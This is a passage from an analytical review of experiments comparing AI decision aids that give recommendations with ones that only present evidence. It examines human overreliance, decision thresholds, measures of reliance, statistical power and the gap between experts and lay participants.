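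Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, both when the theme is present and when it is absent. Its "yes" is then 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.3 times as likely when the theme is present as when it is absent. After a "yes", a person with a d' of 1 should lower their criterion by log(2.3) = 0.85. After a "no", they should raise it by the same amount.

A single criterion calculated over all the puzzles can misrepresent this behaviour. If a cautious person starts with a criterion of 1.16 and follows the advice correctly, their criterion is 0.31 after a "yes" and 2.01 after a "no". They will have hits on 42% of the puzzles with the theme and false alarms on 7% of the others. These totals give an overall criterion of 0.85. The person appears to have lowered their criterion by 0.31, close to the shift in the explanation group, although they raised it after a "no" as much as they lowered it after a "yes".

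This cannot easily explain the whole result. The same person's d' would rise from 1 to 1.3, but Benk and Miller found no significant difference in sensitivity between the groups. Participants may have followed the AI's "yes" more readily than its "no", which would be a real bias. Checking this would require calculating the criterion separately for puzzles where the AI said yes and those where it said no.

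A stable threshold is useful if someone else will combine the person's judgement with the AI's, because two independent opinions are more useful than one opinion and a copy of it. A person making the final decision alone has to combine the two themselves, and Meyer and Kuchar describe several experiments in which people gave a useful aid too little weight. People can also do worse than they would alone if they trust a poor aid too much.

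### The claim about experts

Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible to these shifts as novices. They base this on a knowledge test that participants took before the puzzles. People who knew more had higher sensitivity, but knowledge had no significant effect on the criterion.

The paper notes that the participants were all lay people and calls for studies of experts. Knowing more about word puzzles than other members of the public is not much like years of professional practice, in which people learn how common a disease is and the consequences of each mistake.

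The analysis shows no clear sign that knowledgeable people had higher or lower thresholds overall, but this doesn't establish whether knowledge protects people from the effect of a recommendation. The researchers would have to test whether the shift was smaller among participants who knew more, and they report no such test.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) suggests that experts' thresholds do change, but don't always fall. Three breast radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. They read the images first without AI, then with it at least six weeks later. The AI had been set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it flagged few images.

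| | Cancers found | False alarms | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 33% | 1.33 | −0.21 |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.75 | +0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% | 4% | 2.25 | +0.63 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published counts. With the AI, the radiologists required more evidence before recalling a woman, and their criterion moved about halfway to the AI's. They found 23 fewer cancers but raised 71 fewer false alarms. A recommendation may therefore pull people towards the AI's threshold, whether that is higher or lower than theirs. The same process would explain why people's thresholds fell in the puzzle experiment if the AI there said yes more readily than they did, but Benk and Miller do not report how often it said yes.

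The mammogram study also has weaknesses. The radiologists always read without AI first, and two of the three co-wrote the paper. The study did not compare them with beginners, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite earlier research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI's mistakes. If that is right, experience reduces the influence of a recommendation but does not remove it.

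## Why the studies disagree and how far they can be compared

Five experiments gave some people a recommendation and others evidence without an answer. The table leaves out the x-ray studies because nobody in them received a recommendation.

| Task | Participants | AI accuracy | How the evidence appeared | Result for the evidence group, compared with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 302 lay people | 50% | Automatically for one price band, by menu for the others | Fewer AI mistakes repeated, more correct answers missed, better Brier score, no clear difference in time |
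| True-or-false claims | 80 lay people | 78% | Automatically | Fewer AI mistakes repeated, more correct answers missed, lower accuracy overall |
| Income estimates | 375 lay people | 75% | Automatically for one group, on demand for another | No significant difference in Brier score or workload, slower than a bare recommendation |
| Trauma care | 35 clinicians | 75% | Automatically, but only as a summary | No significant difference in accuracy or time |
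| Word puzzles | 290 lay people | 70% | As the user explored it | No significant difference in Brier score, slower, higher threshold for "yes" than with an explained recommendation |

The papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. The house-price and true-or-false experiments found the same trade-off, but the papers' conclusions differ on whether it was worth making. Mixed results are also normal in the wider field. Raees and Papangelis found that attempts to improve people's reliance on AI helped in seven of the studies they reviewed, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

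### The AI's error rate

The AI was wrong on half of the houses but on only 22% to 30% of the cases in the other four experiments. A higher error rate favours a design that reduces overreliance. This report uses the published house-price rates to estimate roughly how much this matters, a calculation the researchers did not make.

Let p be the AI's accuracy, and s the chance that a user who departs from a wrong AI answer is right. Then

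User's accuracy = p × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − p) × (1 − overreliance) × s

The house-price rates give

Recommending design: 0.8219p + 0.2614s(1 − p)

Evidence-presenting design: 0.7558p + 0.4670s(1 − p)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the lead of the evidence-presenting design:

Lead = 0.2056s(1 − p) − 0.0661p

The two designs do equally well when accuracy p = 0.2056s ÷ (0.2056s + 0.0661), which is about 76% if s = 1 and 61% if s = 0.5. Above that accuracy, the recommending design does better.

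The value of s depends on the task. On a yes-or-no question it is always 1, because anyone who rejects the wrong answer is left with the right one. With three price bands, someone who rejects a wrong one still has two to choose from and would be right half the time by guessing. But the formula in the house-price paper counts every wrong answer as overreliance, so if the researchers applied it as printed, s is 1 there too.

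| AI accuracy | Lead if s = 1 | Lead if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +7.0 points | +1.8 points |
| 70% | +1.5 points | −1.5 points |
| 75% | +0.2 points | −2.4 points |
| 90% | −3.9 points | −4.9 points |

The income, trauma and word-puzzle experiments all asked yes-or-no questions and used an AI that was right 70% to 75% of the time. At that accuracy, the rates from the house-price study imply a lead of less than two points, which is far too small for any of the three to detect. Their null results are therefore consistent with the house-price result.

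With s = 1, chance differences between participants alone could put the break-even point anywhere from roughly 60% to 95%, and a different set of 12 houses could move it further.

The calculation also assumes that overreliance and underreliance stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes. They may not, because people who learn that an AI is usually right tend to follow it more. The break-even point also depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. Half of its mistakes about the houses were confident ones, whereas in ordinary use a well-calibrated AI makes most of its mistakes when it is unsure. Evidence for several answers should help most in those unsure cases, so having more of them would raise the break-even point in favour of showing evidence.

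The rates vary between tasks. In the true-or-false experiment, the break-even point was 60%, and overreliance fell by one and a half points for every point that underreliance rose, compared with three points in the house-price study. If the AI had been wrong about half the claims, the evidence group would have led by about 3.5 points, half its lead on houses. The error rate therefore explains only part of the disagreement. A direct test would use the same cases and displays and change only how often the AI is wrong, which none of the five experiments did.

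### Agreement with a hidden answer

People in the evidence group never see the AI's answer, but they can still make the same mistake as the AI, just as two people can misread the same misleading x-ray without relying on each other. For this group, "overreliance" calculated from final answers is therefore a rate of shared mistakes.

Suppose two groups of 100 people judge a case that the AI gets wrong, and 50 people in each group would make the same mistake without help. If 65 make it after seeing a recommendation and 45 after seeing evidence, the usual formula gives overreliance of 65% and 45%, even though the recommendation added only 15 mistakes and the evidence prevented five. The 20-point difference between the designs is still valid, because random assignment gives both groups the same expected baseline. The house-price study's difference in overreliance is therefore valid too, although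 the study had no unaided group.

A control group supplies the baseline, but only for the group as a whole. The 15 extra mistakes could come from 15 people whom the AI misled, or from 20 whom it misled and five whom it prompted to think again. To tell these apart, researchers can ask each person for an answer before showing the AI's. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two measures based on that first answer:

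Relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer) ÷ (cases in which the first answer is wrong and the AI is right)

Relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept) ÷ (cases in which the first answer is right and the AI is wrong)

If 15 of the 50 people who started with the right answer switch to the AI's wrong one, relative self-reliance is 35 ÷ 50, or 70%. The calculation excludes the other 50 people because they had already made the same mistake as the AI. Raees and Papangelis point out that under the older method, all of those who keep their wrong answer count as overreliant.

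Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 collected a first answer, but none of the five comparisons in the table reports an unaided first answer. The trauma experiment logged when participants first chose an answer, but in two of its three conditions the summary was already on the screen. Asking for a first answer can itself change the result, however.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance more strictly, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own:

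Reliance = P(final answer is the AI's | the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

A reanalysis of an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews left out the conditions without a recommendation because its definition of reliance requires one. Under this definition, a design that presents evidence instead of a recommendation has no reliance rate.

Researchers could still measure the influence of the evidence by recording a first answer, showing the evidence, and counting how many people move towards the AI's hidden answer. A second group would answer twice without seeing anything new, to show how many people change their minds anyway. The influence measured this way would differ from deference to a recommendation, since someone convinced by bad evidence has at least examined it.

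A simpler option is to ask whether people with the aid do better than people without it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers do this instead of measuring reliance. The comparison works equally well for both designs, and every experiment in the table except the house-price study had the required unaided condition.

### Following the AI less and following it more selectively

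A low rate of reliance is not a benefit in itself, because the overall rate doesn't show whether people are rejecting the AI's mistakes or its correct answers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two-thirds of cases and people who follow it in two-thirds. They could be right every time if they reject only its mistakes, but just a third of the time if they reject only its correct answers.

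Guo and colleagues therefore divide a person's lost score into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate them, the researchers first calculate the best score a perfectly rational person could achieve by choosing between the human's answer and the AI's in each case. They then calculate the best score that person could achieve while following the AI only as often as the real participants did. Reliance loss is the difference between these two scores, and discrimination loss is the difference between the second score and the participants' actual score.

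They applied this method to the law school questions in the explanation experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants followed the AI too often, but that lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall came from accepting its answers in the wrong cases. If the same holds elsewhere, a display that makes people more sceptical will achieve little unless it also helps them tell good answers from bad.

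The published rates allow a rough check of whether evidence makes people more selective about when they agree with the AI. In the house-price study, people given a recommendation agreed with the AI on 82% of the houses it got right and 74% of those it got wrong, a gap of eight points. People given evidence agreed on 76% and 53%, a gap of 22 points. In the true-or-false experiment, the gap was 22 points for people given a verdict with one explanation and 29 for those given explanations on both sides. In both experiments, the evidence groups agreed with the AI less often, but their agreement depended more on whether it was right.

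On this reading, the two studies found a similar benefit, and the true-or-false group did worse overall because its AI was right too often for the extra scepticism to help. The gaps are only a crude substitute for Guo and colleagues' method, because people's own knowledge also produces a gap. People who had no help and never saw the AI's verdict still agreed with it on 61% of the claims it got right and 51% of those it got wrong, a gap of 10 points. Each group in that experiment had only 16 people, so the difference between gaps of 22 and 29 points could easily be due to chance.

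### Evidence takes time to read, with or without an answer

The experiments also used different recommending designs. The house-price group saw a recommendation with a chart explaining it, while the people in the income experiment who scored best saw only a percentage. The income group most like the house-price one saw a recommendation together with the evidence, and people who saw the evidence alone had a Brier score 0.016 better than that group's. The improvement in the house-price study was 0.023, on a different scale. The income difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 0.049 better to 0.017 worse), but it is in the same direction as the house-price result. Comparing evidence with a bare recommendation hides this similarity.

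The same distinction explains most of the disagreement about time. In Kornowicz's experiment, people took 56 seconds per case with evidence alone and 57 seconds with evidence and a recommendation. They spent the extra time reading the evidence, and withholding the recommendation did not add to it. Both house-price groups had charts to read, which is probably why they took about the same time. The word-puzzle group that explored evidence was 20 seconds slower than a group that saw only "yes" or "no". In the trauma experiment, people worked at the pace of the recorded voice.

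Reported workload did not rise with reading time in the income experiment. Kornowicz notes that this conflicts with a 2023 study by Herm, which found that workload increased with time on the task. The small number of cases may explain the conflict, as may imprecise measurement. On a scale from 0 to 1, the evidence-only group rated its workload 0.03 higher than the control group did (95% confidence interval about −0.02 to 0.07).

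People may also adjust how hard they work. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. Someone who receives twice as much material can skim it and feel no more tired. If participants did that in the income experiment, equal workload would show that they limited their effort, and we could infer little from it about how demanding the evidence is to read properly. An experimenter could test this by asking participants questions about the evidence afterwards.

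### What a null result can rule out

A researcher chooses a sample size by deciding how large a difference the experiment should be able to detect. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. The house-price researchers planned for a fairly small difference and 80% power, while Kornowicz planned for a medium difference, 90% power and a stricter significance threshold.

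His AI could not plausibly have produced a medium difference. The control group could have improved its Brier score by 0.022 by copying the AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, he would have needed about 390 people in each group, but his groups had between 62 and 91.

Benk and Miller describe performance in their experiment as "identical" across the designs because the Brier scores did not differ significantly. With about 58 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy would be at least four to six percentage points, depending on whether the training puzzles are included, and a difference of that size would matter to a forensic laboratory.

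To show that two designs perform alike, researchers need an equivalence test. They first decide on the smallest difference that would matter in practice, then calculate the 90% confidence interval for the actual difference. If the whole interval lies within the limit they set, they can conclude that the designs are close enough to count as equal. If the interval includes zero but extends past the limit, the result is inconclusive.

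The income experiment falls into this second category. People who automatically saw the evidence scored 0.012 worse than those who saw only a recommendation, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.014 better to 0.038 worse. A reasonable limit would be 0.022, the entire gain people could get by copying the AI. The interval extends well beyond that limit, so the evidence display could have been as good as the recommendation or noticeably worse. The trauma experiment's comparison between the summary alone and the summary with a recommendation is just as inconclusive.

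Cabitza and colleagues ran a one-sided version of this, a non-inferiority test, in their 2025 x-ray study, but they compared doctors with their own first answers, not with doctors who received a recommendation.

### Lay participants and expert users

Four of the five comparisons used lay people, which is normal for this research. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies did so, and that nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Large samples are cheap to recruit online, whereas Mastrianni and colleagues recruited from six hospital systems and enrolled only 35 clinicians.

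Lay people and experts may respond so differently that results from one group do not apply to the other. In the true-or-false experiment, lay people with a single explanation were far less accurate when the AI was wrong. In the trauma experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in clinicians' accuracy between correct and incorrect recommendations (p = .47), partly because most clinicians had answered before the recommendation appeared. The researchers also suggest that trained people are less inclined to depend on such a system. If they are right, an evidence-presenting design can do less to reduce overreliance among experts, and would have to help them judge the evidence better to be useful.

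AI advice could both help and harm lay people more than experts. Orson Xu, who led a study in which physicians and members of the public diagnosed skin lesions, says in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that AI often misleads the people it could help most. That is a reason to study beginners as well as experts, but on tasks they would face in practice. A medical student reading a scan has some training and a reason to care about the answer, unlike a paid volunteer guessing house prices in another country.

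None of the five experiments tested Miller's full design on experts, the users he had in mind. The only experiment with experts showed them a summary instead.

### Effects that take time to appear

All five experiments were short. The income experiment had four cases and the longest had 20, so they mainly show how people respond to an unfamiliar display. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use an aid repeatedly. They separate the effects as follows:

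Immediate effect = result the first time a person has the aid − result without it

Habituation effect = result after repeated use − result the first time

Total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The two parts can have opposite signs. People might make worse decisions at first with three unfamiliar bar charts and better ones after a month of practice. Or they might read all the evidence in the first week and stop opening it by the tenth. A short experiment would give the wrong answer either way. Kornowicz saw one small change even within four cases. People took longer to open the evidence in the first case than in later ones, probably because they were still finding their way around the screen.

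Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have used an aid and then lose it with people who never had it. A negative effect would mean the aid had weakened their skills. The effect matters for the comparison because an evidence-presenting design is supposed to keep people reasoning for themselves. The word-puzzle experiment did not measure the effect because participants kept their aid throughout.

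Their proposed trial would measure all of these effects. Some participants have the aid throughout, and others never have it. A third group starts without it and receives it at staggered times, while a fourth starts with it and loses it at staggered times. Researchers comparing the two designs would need such groups for each one. The trial needs more participants because fewer people contribute to the estimate of the total effect at any given time. That would be difficult with specialists, since it is already hard to recruit enough of them for a simple comparison.

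### Miller's part in the research

Miller proposed the evidence-presenting design and co-wrote two of the five comparisons, on house prices and word puzzles. Both conclude in its favour. The other three comparisons, by researchers who had not proposed the design, found no clear advantage in accuracy. Yin and colleagues, including Miller, present their 2026 paper as the basis for a long-term research programme on the design.

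This pattern proves little across five such different studies, and it is not evidence of misconduct. The house-price study is the only one that found better decisions, but it also had the least accurate AI, so nobody can tell from these results whether Miller's involvement made any difference. The paper also reports findings that count against the design, including the rise in underreliance and the house on which the evidence misled everyone.

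Researchers' expectations are more likely to influence choices with no obviously correct answer. Testing with an AI that was wrong half the time favoured the evidence-presenting design, and so did calling a lower threshold for "yes" a bias without establishing which threshold was best. Kornowicz preregistered his experiment, which limited his freedom to make such choices. Similar caution applies to the x-ray studies, because Cabitza's group was testing its own protocol.
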